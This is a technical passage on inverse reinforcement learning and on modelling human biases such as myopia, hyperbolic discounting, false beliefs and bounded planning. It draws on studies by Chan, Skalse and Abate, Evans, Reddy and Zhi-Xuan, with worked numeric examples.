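A small grid of ice and holes shows how the error arises. A large reward lies far away, beyond a hole, and a smaller one is nearby. A person who plans only a few steps ahead doesn't take the far reward into account and walks to the near one. An observer who assumes that she considered everything and made only random errors will wrongly conclude that the far reward isn't worth much more to her than the near one.

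An imperfect model of the bias can still help. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but had its strength wrong did much better than one who assumed the errors were random. Even confusing two forms of short-sightedness, steep discounting and a fixed planning horizon, was better than ignoring short-sightedness. A household assistant may benefit a good deal from knowing that someone tends to underestimate how long cooking takes, even before it knows by how much.

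### Why a biased person can reveal more than a rational one

Chan and colleagues found that when the observer had the correct model and enough data, every bias except the one based on loss aversion had at least one setting that led to better inference than perfect rationality. They had expected perfectly rational behaviour to make inference easiest. With 30 steps of behaviour, the most informative person was an optimist, followed by someone who treated all the possible outcomes of an action as almost equally likely, and then someone who made random errors.

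The same policy is often optimal for many reward functions. On the ice, a rational person makes the detour to the far reward of 4 whether the near one is worth 1 or nothing, so an observer can't tell from her route which it is. The short-sighted person goes to the near reward if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth nothing. Her mistake depends on what she values, so an observer who understands the mistake can use it to infer her values.

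A proof in the paper uses an even simpler case. Someone repeatedly chooses between an option worth nothing and one worth θ, where θ is 1, 2, 3 or some larger whole number. A rational person always takes the second option, which shows only that θ is positive. A noisily rational person with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if θ is 1, 88% if it is 2 and 95% if it is 3, so an observer can infer θ from her error rate. By adding more possible values for θ, Chan and colleagues can make the difference in how much the two people's choices reveal about θ as large as they like. However, the observer has to know β, because a rate of 88% fits both θ = 2 with β = 1 and θ = 1 with β = 2.

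They repeated the comparison in a driving simulator. A driver wants to merge into the right-hand lane while keeping to a target speed of 1.2, but the two cars in that lane are travelling at 0.8. The observer has to infer which of four possible weights (0.5, 1, 2 or 4) the driver gives to speed. At each moment the driver plans a certain number of steps ahead, takes the first step and plans again. The observer knows how many steps ahead the driver plans.

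| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.562 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.004 |

An observer who knows only that the four weights are equally likely has a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386. The information gained is the reduction from that figure, so it can be at most 1.386. Watching the driver who plans three steps ahead yields half of this maximum, about as much as ruling out two of the four weights, while watching the one who plans seven steps ahead yields practically nothing.

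With seven steps of foresight, the driver merges between the two cars regardless of how much weight she puts on speed. With three or five steps, a driver who puts enough weight on speed starts to pass the car in front, which offers more immediate progress, and leaves the road in doing so. Drivers with lower weights still merge. Because a short-sighted driver's behaviour depends on the weight, an observer can learn something about the weight by seeing what she does.

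The weight doesn't affect the best manoeuvre in this traffic, but it could on a different road. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. This would be safer in a simulator than on a motorway, and nobody had tested it on real people. With a rough model of someone's planning bias, a robot can infer what she wants better than by assuming her errors are noise, but it usually needs a precise model to learn more from those errors than it would have from good decisions.

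### How wrong the model can be

No assistant will have an exact model of a person. Skalse and Abate (2024) observe in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would settle many of the main questions of cognitive science. The practical question is whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct inference.

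An earlier paper by Skalse and Abate, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), works out which errors are harmless, assuming the assistant has unlimited data. The answer depends on what the assistant needs. If it only needs a reward function with the right optimal policies, assuming noisy rationality does no harm as long as the person takes every action at least occasionally and the best action most often, even if the errors don't follow the exponential formula. A typist who occasionally hits the wrong key meets this condition, but the smoker doesn't, because he takes the action he considers best less often than the alternative.

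An assistant that cannot carry out the best policy must also know which of the remaining policies the person would prefer. Skalse and Abate prove that noisy rationality can still yield a reward function that ranks all policies correctly if β is wrong, but not if any other part of the model is wrong. A wrong β multiplies every inferred difference by the same positive number, as when the smoker's 2.2 became 22, so the ranking doesn't change. The assumption of an error-free planner tolerates no misspecification, even when the reward function only has to identify the best policy.

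A wrong discount factor causes harm under either requirement. The proof uses potential shaping, which changes rewards without changing behaviour. Suppose a reward function gives a woman −980 for entering a room, 20 for every further step she spends there, and 1,000 for leaving. If her discount factor is 0.98, these amounts always cancel out. For example, if she goes in and straight out again, she loses 980 on entering and gains 1,000 a step later, which is worth 0.98 × 1,000 = 980 at the time she enters. She would behave the same way without these rewards, so an observer who believes that her discount factor is 0.98 has no evidence against them.

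But suppose her discount factor is really 0.99. Going in and out is then worth −980 + 990 = 10. An assistant that had inferred these payments and planned with the right discount factor would calculate that she gains 10 every time she goes in and out of the room. Multiplying the payments by a thousand would raise the false gain to 10,000, so even a tiny error in the discount factor can do great harm. The same problem arises when the observer is wrong about the probabilities of outcomes. A prize of 1,000 for heads and a fine of 1,000 for tails cancel out if the coin is fair, but are worth 20 a toss on average if it lands heads 51% of the time.

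Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure this harm as the distance between two reward functions, on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where one ranking is the reverse of the other. Two unrelated functions are about 0.5 apart. If the assumed discount factor or outcome probabilities are wrong by any amount, the theory cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5. This holds for almost every planner in common use, including the error-free one and both versions of noisy rationality.

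These theorems are about guarantees, which fail if there is a single bad case, even an implausible one. An assistant that starts with sensible expectations about what people value would give little or no probability to a reward function in which someone loses 980 by walking into her own kitchen. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions may avoid some of their negative results. But the restriction must not exclude the person's real reward function, and it rests on knowledge that the assistant did not get from watching her.

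Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, although they too begin with a bad case. They prove that when actions vary continuously, an observer's model can be arbitrarily close to a person's true policy in every state and still lead the observer to infer a wildly wrong reward function. In their example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1 and prefers numbers near 0, but hugely overvalues a tiny interval around 1. Because the interval is so small, the standard model describes her almost perfectly. But if the one choice the observer sees falls inside it, the observer concludes that she likes high numbers.

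The construction places the person's quirk exactly where the observer happens to look, and Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice. They go on to show that the error is limited if behaviour responds smoothly to reward, in a sense they call strong log-concavity. Roughly, once a higher reward for chocolate has made someone prefer it to vanilla, raising that reward further never makes her switch back. Under this condition,

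expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model

where c is larger the more sharply behaviour points to one reward function. The error in the model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, averaged over the states that the person visits. As the model of the person improves, the limit on the error in the reward shrinks in proportion.

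Their simulations fitted this pattern, with small errors in the model leading to small errors in the inferred reward. In grid worlds and the game Lunar Lander, they gave simulated players various biases, such as planning too short-sightedly or misjudging how the controls work, and inferred a single unknown number from the behaviour (in Lunar Lander, the position of the landing pad). Next they collected Lunar Lander games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, and trained a policy to imitate them. As they shifted the observer's model from a near-perfect pilot towards this imitation, the inferred position of the pad became more accurate.

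This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from an easy case. The observer had only one number to infer, and the best model in the comparison was an exact copy of the policy that had generated the data. Skalse and Abate also object to the measure of error, because two reward functions can have nearly identical values and yet rank all policies in opposite orders, for example if one gives tea +0.001 and the other −0.001. They add that nobody has established whether strong log-concavity usually holds. Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation task in which a natural policy violates it, and warn that relying on the limit where the condition fails could lead to disastrous inferences that nobody notices.

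Even if the limit holds, it offers protection only when the model is nearly right. If a person does something 90% of the time and the model predicts 85%, the divergence is about 0.01. The smoker prefers not to smoke, by the same 2.2/β as before, so noisy rationality predicts that he will smoke on one day in ten, but he smokes on nine. The divergence is 0.9 × ln 9 − 0.1 × ln 9, or about 1.76, more than a hundred times as great. Adjusting β cannot make it small, because at best, with β = 0, the model predicts that he smokes half the time. To get closer, the assistant needs a planner in which a man who prefers not to smoke usually smokes.

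## False beliefs and temptation

A man who would rather not smoke may still smoke on nine days in ten for at least two reasons. He may have a false belief, such as that his brand is harmless. Or he may know the facts and want to stop, but give more weight to a cigarette within reach than to his health in thirty years. Both cause systematic deviations from his goal, and an assistant can try to infer them along with the goal by looking for the combination of goal, beliefs and bias that best explains what he does.

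### The student who misses her deadline

A person has a *false belief* when she is confident of something untrue. She then does what would serve her goal if the belief were true. The belief may be about a fact, such as whether a café is open, or about the effect of her own actions, such as how much she can write in a day. It may come from missing information, bad reasoning or poor memory.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before it is due, expects the work to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. She probably wanted to finish on time and underestimated the work, rather than wanting to lose sleep and miss the deadline. Noisy rationality cannot correct for this, because it gives an observer no reason to expect underestimates more than overestimates. An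 observer who assumes it would think it just as likely that she overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later than she did.

People's misjudgements tend to err in the same direction. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would submit their theses. The 33 who submitted before the researchers stopped keeping records had predicted an average of 33.9 days and took an average of 55.5. Only 29.7% of all the students finished by the date they had given as their best estimate, and only 48.7% finished by the date they had given assuming everything went as badly as possible. Yet predicted and actual times correlated at 0.77, so the predictions were quite informative, and an assistant that knew the usual size of the error could correct for it.

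These students took about 1.6 times as long as they expected. With the same overrun, the work the graduate student expected to take two weeks would take 23 days, which is still less than a month. If a wrong estimate was the only reason she missed the deadline, her error must have been larger than average. Buehler and colleagues also remark that most students hand in assignments on time, though few hand them in early. A wrong estimate is a good explanation for the missed deadline, but an assistant should also consider others.

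To weigh the explanations, the assistant applies Bayes' rule to goals and beliefs jointly:

P(goal, belief | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal, belief) × P(goal, belief)

Suppose we start with a probability of 0.5 that the student cares about the deadline, and expect a student who doesn't care to miss it nine times in ten. If we assume that students accurately estimate how long their work will take, we might expect one who cares to miss it only one time in ten. The missed deadline then lowers the probability that she cares to 0.1. If we allow for underestimates and expect a student who cares to miss it five times in ten, the probability falls only to 0.36, so the missed deadline is much weaker evidence that she doesn't care.

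Assuming the wrong bias can be as harmful as assuming none. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that attributes the student's behaviour to a strong pull towards immediate rewards. It might conclude that she enjoys long nights of writing for their own sake, and delete the unfinished paper so that she can enjoy writing it again.

### How temptation reverses a preference

The usual formal account of temptation is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a person multiplies the value of something d days away by

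1 / (1 + kd)

where k sets how steeply she discounts. With k = 1, she values 100 dollars now at 100 and 110 dollars tomorrow at 110/2 = 55, so she takes the 100. If the payments are 30 and 31 days away, she values them at 100/31 = 3.23 and 110/32 = 3.44, so she prefers the 110. A month later the first payment has become "now", and she switches to the 100. Nothing has changed except the date. The two options are equally attractive when the smaller is nine days away (100/10 and 110/11 are both 10), so that is when her preference reverses.

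She abandons her earlier plan only because the moment of choice has come closer, which is called *time inconsistency*. This doesn't happen with the discount factor γ of a standard Markov decision process, where each extra day multiplies the value by the same number. If γ is 0.95, the later payment is worth 110 × 0.95 = 104.5 for every 100 of the earlier one, whether the choice is today or next month. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that exponential discounting is the only form that never produces such reversals.

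A planner that discounts hyperbolically fits the smoker's behaviour. Suppose a cigarette gives him 5 at once and takes away 8 a day later, and k = 1. When he can light it now, smoking is worth 5 − 8/2 = 1 more to him than abstaining. The evening before, with both consequences a day further off, it was worth 5/2 − 8/3, or about −0.17, so he resolved not to smoke. Without discounting, smoking leaves him 3 worse off. If he also makes random errors with β = 2.2, the model predicts that he smokes on nine days in ten, which matches what he does. An assistant with this model can explain his behaviour without concluding that he is better off smoking.

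Other models can describe the same struggle. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2018) models the decision-maker as two systems, following psychological theories that separate impulse from deliberation. An observer who treats such a person as a single rational actor can infer the wrong goals and then recommend interventions that leave the person worse off, while an algorithm adapted to the two systems recovers the goals. The economists Ericson and Laibson use the broader term "present-focused preferences" for models in which people give priority to what they experience now. They note that these models need not involve time inconsistency, so wanting something now doesn't prove that a person will regret it.

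### Foreseeing one's own temptation

What a person does over several steps depends on how she expects herself to act later, as well as on the discount formula. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a gym example. Buying a membership is worth −1, exercising −16 and the later benefits of exercise +30, while going home is worth 0. Each step takes one unit of time, and k = 1. Before she buys the membership, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is more than going home. Once she has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, which is less than going home.

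A *naive* person assumes that she will later want what she wants now. She buys a gym membership, expecting to exercise, but then goes home instead. A *sophisticated* person correctly predicts that her wants will change. She knows she wouldn't use a membership, so she never buys one. Skalse and Abate add a *resolute* person, who sticks to her original plan and exercises. All three have the same reward function and discount rate, but an onlooker sees the first waste money, the second seem to have no interest in fitness, and the third get fit.

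Formally, the naive and sophisticated planners differ in a single place. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, write the expected value of action a in state s, at a delay of d from the moment of planning, as

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + expected value of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

where U(s, a) is the undiscounted reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is what she expects to do there. The naive person predicts a′ by evaluating her options at delay d + 1, as they look from today. The sophisticated person predicts it at delay 0, as they will look when she gets there. When either of them acts, her own delay is 0. Both choose by noisy rationality, so this model keeps random error and adds the bias to it.

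Naivety can also make someone put off a task for ever. In slides accompanying the paper, Evans and colleagues describe a person who promises to comment on a friend's draft. Commenting lowers her utility by 1, once. Having helped then adds R on each remaining day of an eight-day period, while each day she delays subtracts a tiny amount. Someone who doesn't discount future utility will help if R is above about 0.17, because six days of benefit remain.

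If she instead has k = 1, delaying by a day makes the effort feel half as great, and she gives up one day's R, which is also discounted by half. Ignoring the tiny cost, she prefers tomorrow to today whenever R is below 1. But if R is above about 0.41, helping tomorrow looks worthwhile when she makes the promise. With R at 0.5, the help is worth three times the effort to her, yet she promises it and never gives it. Evans and colleagues used two models to infer R from a week of this behaviour. Both gave low estimates, but the one that allowed for discounting gave a higher one, because temptation could explain part of the delay. The correction is limited because a person who never helps has given some evidence that she doesn't much want to.

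### Two routes to a restaurant

The main example in the paper by Evans and colleagues is a small grid of streets with a Vegetarian Cafe, a Noodle Shop and two branches of a Donut Store. One branch is near the starting point, and the other is on the shortest route to the cafe.

A naive walker sets off for the cafe by the shortest route, reaches the farther of two donut branches and goes in. Her route makes sense if the cafe seemed better from a distance and the donut seemed better at the door. If she had wanted a donut all along, she would have gone to the nearer branch, and if she had simply wanted the cafe, she would have kept walking. A sophisticated walker with similar preferences takes a longer route that avoids the farther branch, and eats at the cafe. Without that detour, she would go straight to the nearer branch unless she correctly predicted that she valued the cafe enough to walk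 past the farther one.

The naive route is quite informative about how much the walker values each place. Suppose the nearer donut branch is two steps away, the second is three, and the cafe is two steps beyond that. A donut is worth 10, each restaurant gives its whole value on arrival, and k = 1. If the cafe were worth less than 20, its discounted value at the start would be below 20/6, and she would have gone to the nearer branch, whose discounted value was 10/3. If it were worth more than 30, she would have walked past the second branch, because the cafe's discounted value from there would be more than 10. So she values the cafe at between 20 and 30. In the paper's version, each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another one step later, so the model can represent a donut as pleasant now and disappointing soon after.

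The observer in the model does not know any of these quantities in advance. It considers many possible people, each with their own rewards for the restaurants, beliefs about which are open, discount rate k and level of noise. Each person either does not discount, discounts naively or discounts sophisticatedly. The observer starts with a uniform prior over a limited range for every quantity. It then applies Bayes' rule to the observed route to get a joint probability distribution over all the quantities.

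The distribution is joint because the explanations depend on each other. The model explains the naive route by either naivety or very large random errors. For the detour, the cafe's value and k have to be in balance. If the cafe were worth too little, she would have gone for a donut, and if it were worth a great deal compared with the strength of the temptation, she could have taken the short route safely. If there is a closed Noodle Shop on the detour, she may have been heading there without knowing that it was shut. If she strongly believed it was open, the detour fits best when she also likes noodles. If she knew it was shut, the detour is no evidence about whether she likes noodles.

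Evans and colleagues then gave the model three trips by one person, who ate donuts on two of them and took the long way round to the cafe on the other. The model assigned a probability of 0.59, with a margin of 0.05, to her preferring the cafe. An observer whose model leaves out time inconsistency infers that she prefers donuts and must treat the cafe trip as noise. The detour outweighs the two donut trips because someone who wanted donuts would have little reason to take a longer route to avoid them, while someone who wanted the cafe might still give in on other days. The probability of 0.59 is only a little better than even, and it depends partly on the prior, since it rose when the researchers gave high levels of noise a lower prior probability.

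### Comparing the model with human judges

Evans and colleagues tested whether people make similar inferences. In their first experiment, 120 participants learned that the walker knew which restaurants were open, and saw two earlier trips that suggested the walker liked the Vegetarian Cafe. One group then saw the naive route and the other saw the detour. Both groups used a scale from 1 to 3 to rate four explanations, which the researchers had taken from the most common answers in a pilot study. Participants rated giving in to temptation highest for the naive route and avoiding temptation highest for the detour. They found it less plausible that the walker wanted variety, or simply preferred donuts or a long walk.

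Unlike in the first experiment, participants in the second saw no earlier trips and did not know whether the walker was well informed. They wrote their own explanations, 31 for the naive route and 40 for the detour. This time, false beliefs and plain preferences were more common explanations than temptation. One participant suggested that the walker had not known about the closer donut shop, and another that he might like the second one better. The model also ranked temptation lower, because temptation explains the route only within a narrow range of preferences, as in the example with the values of 20 and 30. The model and the participants had the same three leading explanations, but this was almost guaranteed because the only other category was "other".

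The third experiment showed 50 people the three trips and asked which restaurant the walker preferred. Evans and colleagues report that 54% chose the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 points, compared with the model's 0.59. That range includes an even split. The margin also looks too small, because for 50 people giving one answer each, 7 points is the standard error, and a 95% margin would be about 14. The result therefore does not establish that most people would infer a preference for the cafe. But it is evidence against the idea that people assume someone likes best whatever she chooses most often, because then nearly everyone would have said donuts.

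The model's agreement with human judges shows that it captures some everyday reasoning about temptation and ignorance, which is useful if an assistant needs to reach conclusions that people find sensible. As with the maze experiments, though, the judges may be wrong. Buehler and colleagues found that people tended to overestimate how long someone else would take to finish a task, whereas people tend to underestimate how long they will take themselves. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority for later work.

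### When a person misunderstands the controls

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) studies false beliefs about how a system responds. Someone who steers a boat as if it were a car turns too late every time. If an observer assumes that she understands boats, he might conclude that she wanted to hit the jetty. The paper's method keeps the noisy-rationality formula but calculates the value of each action from what the person thinks it will do, not what it actually does.

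The observer has to work out what a person believes before it can use those beliefs to infer what she wants. Reddy and colleagues therefore start with tasks where the goal is known, such as reaching a marked square, and look for the beliefs that make her actions most probable. If the goal is always the same square, the observer can explain any action by supposing that she thinks it leads straight there. Using several tasks with different goals rules this out, because one set of beliefs has to explain her actions in all of them. The observer can also assume that her beliefs resemble the real workings of the system, which helps when that assumption is correct.

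In one simulation, a user moved around a seven-by-seven grid with the direction buttons scrambled, so that "left" might move her down. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that she knew what the buttons did, failed to learn her rewards. It succeeded when the researchers first inferred her beliefs from tasks with known goals. A method that tried to learn her beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than inferring the beliefs first. Her beliefs were much easier to infer when the buttons were scrambled the same way on every square than when the scrambling varied.

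Reddy and colleagues then tested twelve people on Lunar Lander, a game in which players use thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags. The players tended to act as if gravity were weaker than it was, and crashed. The game physics that best explained their actions ran slower than the real game. The assistant used this estimate to translate each command, without needing the player's intended landing spot. It calculated where the player would have expected the craft to go next, then fired whichever thruster would bring the craft closest to that position in the real game.

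Each person played 45 games with help and 45 without. The order varied between participants to separate the effect of help from that of practice. With help, they succeeded significantly more often and crashed significantly less. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that the game had carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 without help to 5.25 with it. The assistant helped each player using beliefs inferred from the earlier players, and the researchers later confirmed that the player's own games gave the same result. The players therefore largely shared the same error, which helps an assistant that has little data on any one person.

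The improvement does not prove that the players had a false belief about gravity. The help reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, and someone who understood the physics perfectly but reacted too slowly would also play better in a slower game. Reddy and colleagues accept that people may instead know the real rules but plan with a simpler version because the real one is too hard to calculate. Which explanation is right doesn't matter for landing the craft, but it would matter to an assistant deciding whether to explain the physics or just slow the game down.

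### What evidence would separate the explanations

Heidhues and Strack (2019) show in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* that leaving a task until the last moment is not enough to establish that someone is procrastinating. In their model, the cost or benefit of doing a task varies at random from day to day, as when some evenings are busier than others. A person with no bias may then wait because tomorrow might be easier, and she becomes more likely to act as the deadline approaches because she has fewer chances left. Someone who gives extra weight to the present also becomes more likely to act as the deadline approaches.

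Suppose a person's chance of finishing a task never falls as the deadline nears. Heidhues and Strack prove that any strength of present bias, including none, could produce this record under some pattern of daily costs. This holds even if the observer knows the exact probability of finishing on each day, as long as the person is either sophisticated or fully naive. In one of their examples, the person has no bias, but an observer who knows the mean and variance of her daily costs and assumes the wrong shape for their distribution concludes that she multiplies all future rewards by a factor between 0.56 and 0.82. These results qualify the earlier example by Steinhardt and Evans, in which the observer could detect possible procrastination partly because the cost of the work was the same every day.

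Knowing exactly how someone discounts is not enough either. Skalse and Abate prove that, in almost any single environment, even unlimited observation of people who discount hyperbolically can leave their rewards too uncertain to tell what they would do if they were patient. We can see why by comparing the naive gym buyer, who values the membership at −1, exercise at −16 and its benefits at 30, with a woman who likes owning a membership (+1), mildly dislikes exercise (−1) and gets nothing from it afterwards (0).

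If both are naive with k = 1, each values buying at 1 and, once inside, exercising at −1. They behave identically and even make random errors equally often. But with no discounting, the first woman would be better off by 13 if she bought the membership and exercised, while the second does best to buy it and go home. An assistant that nagged both to exercise would therefore help the first woman and annoy the second.

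The two women would choose differently if each had to decide now, with no chance to back out, whether to exercise in 30 days' time. The first values this at −16/31 + 30/32, or about 0.42, so she agrees. The second values it at −1/31, so she refuses. Choices made well in advance show preferences that temptation hides when the moment comes, provided that the decision is binding, because otherwise either woman could agree without having to exercise.

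Heidhues and Strack propose another kind of evidence, gathered by asking a person each day how much they would pay to have someone else do the task at once. The value of waiting for an easier day falls as the remaining days run out, and it falls more slowly for someone with present bias than for a patient person. In their example, 5 days of answers reveal almost nothing about the bias, but 20 give a precise estimate if the observer already knows the person's long-run discounting. Few people would put up with an assistant asking them this every day for 20 days.

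For the student with the paper, an assistant could look for more ordinary signs.

| Evidence | She underestimates the work | She gives in to temptation | She doesn't mind being late |
|---|---|---|---|
| When she writes | Steadily, but runs out of time | Mostly near the deadline | Whenever it suits her |
| How she reacts to a record of how long her past papers took | Plans for more time | May plan for more time, then still puts off the work | Changes little |
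| Whether she accepts a binding writing schedule a month ahead | Yes, but may make it too short | Yes, if she foresees the temptation | No |

No row is decisive on its own. Steady work from the start, as in the case Shah and colleagues describe, is better explained by a wrong estimate than by temptation. Asking her in advance when she will finish does little to separate the two explanations, because a naive procrastinator also gives too early a date. Such a person has a false belief about her own future behaviour as well as a temptation. Refusing a commitment does not show that she is free of temptation either, since a naive person sees no need for one. Heidhues and Strack find that in their model even a sophisticated person never wants an earlier deadline, because it would leave fewer chances of an easier day.

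The record of past papers is the most useful of these tests because it can help the student as well as inform the assistant. In one experiment by Buehler and colleagues, participants stopped underestimating how long a task would take when the researchers told them to connect their past experience with their prediction. If, after seeing this record, the student allows four weeks instead of two and finishes on time, the assistant has good evidence that she wanted to meet the deadline all along. If she spends the first three of those weeks doing something else, the assistant should give more weight to temptation, or to the possibility that the paper matters less to her than she says.

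## Limited planning, attention and memory

Toddlers can work out what an adult is trying to do from an attempt that fails. Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, tested 24 children aged 18 months on ten tasks in which a man ran into difficulty. In one, he carried magazines to a cabinet and bumped into its closed doors. In another, he dropped a spoon through a hole in a box and groped for it, unaware of a flap in the side. Each task had a control version with similar movements but no sign of a problem the child could solve. In the cabinet control, the man bumped into the doors while trying to lift the magazines onto the top of the cabinet.

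In six of the ten tasks, the children did what would help, such as opening the doors, significantly more often when the man needed it than in the control version. All but two helped at least once. They took 5.2 seconds on average to help, and 84% of the help came before the man had looked at the child or mentioned his problem. *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour*, a later review, lists similar findings from Brazil, Canada, Germany, India and Peru, although infants in some places helped more often than in others.

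Knowing the man's goal was not always enough for children to help him. Hardly any moved a bottle off a chair he was plainly trying to sit on. Bridgers and Gweon (2018), in *Means-Inference as a Source of Variability in Early Helping*, suggest that a helper also has to know what has gone wrong and what to do about it. In an experiment they describe, two- and three-year-olds learned that a toy's yellow button played music, its red button did nothing, and one of the three toys was broken. A woman who wanted music then pressed a button and heard nothing. The children brought her another toy if she had pressed the yellow button, but if she had pressed the red one, they turned her toy over and showed her the yellow button.

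### Mistakes that come from saving effort

People who are neither misinformed nor tempted can still fail, because finding the best plan takes more thought than they can spare. A cook who starts chopping and works out the rest on the way usually eats sooner than one who first compares every possible order of steps, but occasionally finds that the only large pan is already in use. The economist Herbert Simon developed this idea in the 1950s under the name *bounded rationality*. Researchers now call a person *resource-rational* if she makes the best use she can of limited time, attention and memory.

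An observer can infer a person's cognitive limit together with her goal, just as with false beliefs. The limit might be how many steps ahead she thinks, which objects she notices or how quickly she forgets. Noisy rationality does not represent such a limit, because it makes the probability of an error depend only on how much value the person loses by it, not on how hard the better option was to find.

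*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) illustrates the difference with three mazes. In the first, a person goes to a blue star, the only one there. In the second, which has both a blue and an orange star, she goes to the orange one. In the third, the route to the orange star is harder to find but no longer than before, and she goes to the blue star. No fixed pair of values for the two stars makes all three routes optimal. Random error doesn't explain the change either, since neither the values nor the distances have changed. A person who wants the orange star but searches only a short way ahead would behave like this. An assistant that inferred this could tell her which way to turn at the start.

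### Following a plan that is only partly made

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for inferring the goals of a person who plans part of the way, acts, and then plans again. In the main example, the person wants one of three gems in a maze where locked doors block some routes and each key opens only one door.

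She plans by imagining positions she could reach, one after another, until she finds a way to the gem or uses up her budget of positions. The budget varies at random, and the settings in the main experiments imply an average of 38. The probability that she considers position s next is proportional to exp(−f(s)/T), where f(s) is the cost of getting to s plus a rough guess of the remaining distance to the gem, and T sets how random her search is. Her guess ignores doors, so she can head straight for a gem without the keys to reach it. When the search ends, she walks to the last position she considered and plans again from there.

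The observer's algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, runs this planner for many possible goals at once:

1. Start with a set of hypotheses, such as ten for each gem. Each contains a goal and a plan, which is empty at first.
2. When the person moves, check whether each hypothesis already has a plan for that moment. If it doesn't, run the planner to add a few more steps.
3. Compare the predicted position with the observed one, and multiply the hypothesis's weight by the probability of that observation.
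4. When a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, copy those and drop the weakest. The full version can also bring back a discarded goal that has become plausible, or revise a plan from the point where it went wrong.
5. Add up the weights for each gem and divide by the total to get its probability.

MIT CSAIL's *Building machines that better understand human goals* illustrates the procedure with the example of a friend cooking. Once she has made dough, the observer can rule out any plan that doesn't involve baking, and needs to guess only her next few steps, such as slicing apples. The observer never has to think further ahead than she does, which saves a lot of computation.

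### Why failure can be evidence for a goal

Suppose a person wants either a blue gem, which lies behind two doors, or a yellow gem, which needs no key. She has one key and could collect two more, but she opens the first door at once and can then never reach the blue gem. Someone who wants the blue gem and plans only a few steps ahead might do this 40% of the time. Someone who wants the yellow gem has no reason to open the door and might do it 2% of the time. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, the probability that she wants the blue gem is now 0.40/0.42, or about 95%.

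An observer who assumes that she considers everything reaches the opposite conclusion. Opening the door makes the blue gem impossible to get, so he might think that someone who wanted it would open the door only one time in a thousand. The probability that she wants the blue gem then falls to 0.001/0.021, or about 5%.

Backtracking can reveal just as much about a person's goal. In one maze, the person picks up a key, sets off, and then goes back for a second key that she would need only if she wanted the blue gem. Sequential Inverse Plan Search switches its inference to the blue gem when she turns round. The baseline, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, assumes noisy rationality and still gives the yellow gem a high probability, because it treats undoing an earlier move as a fairly likely random error.

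Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the methods on four tasks: the gem maze, driving a taxi passenger to a destination, stacking lettered blocks to spell a word, and attacking computer servers in one of 20 ways. The percentages below show how often each method ranked the right goal first after seeing three quarters of the behaviour.

| Task | Possible goals | Inverse plan search | Baseline | Baseline given the routes in advance | Seconds per step, inverse plan search | Seconds per step, baseline |
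|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% | 2.6 | 0.16 |
| Gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% | 0.86 | 154 |
| Block words | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% | 4.2 | 64 |
| Server attacks | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% | 28 | 1,069 |

The baseline tries to work out the best action in every state for every goal before it starts. This is feasible for the taxi task, which has 125 states, and the baseline was faster there and, by this point, more accurate. The server task has about 10³⁰ states. The baseline's calculation had not converged on that task or in the gem maze, so its accuracy, 5% and 33% respectively, was what guessing would achieve.

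Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also gave the baseline an advantage it couldn't have in practice by telling it in advance which states the person would visit. With this information, the baseline did better than inverse plan search on all four tasks after three-quarters of the behaviour had been observed. After a quarter, inverse plan search did better on every task except the server attacks. For example, it ranked the right gem first in 74% of cases, compared with 44% for the baseline. The main advantages of inverse plan search are therefore that it can finish the calculation and that it often finds the goal sooner, which matters if an assistant has to step in before the person opens the wrong door.

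The inefficient behaviour in this comparison came from the same planner that the algorithm assumes, which helped the algorithm. But the algorithm also identified the goals of five real people fairly well, with 79% accuracy for gems and 73% for words. In a pilot study of ten maze routes, its probabilities correlated at 0.89 with the average judgements of eight human observers, compared with 0.51 for the baseline that was given the routes.

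### Slips, bad plans and mistaken goals

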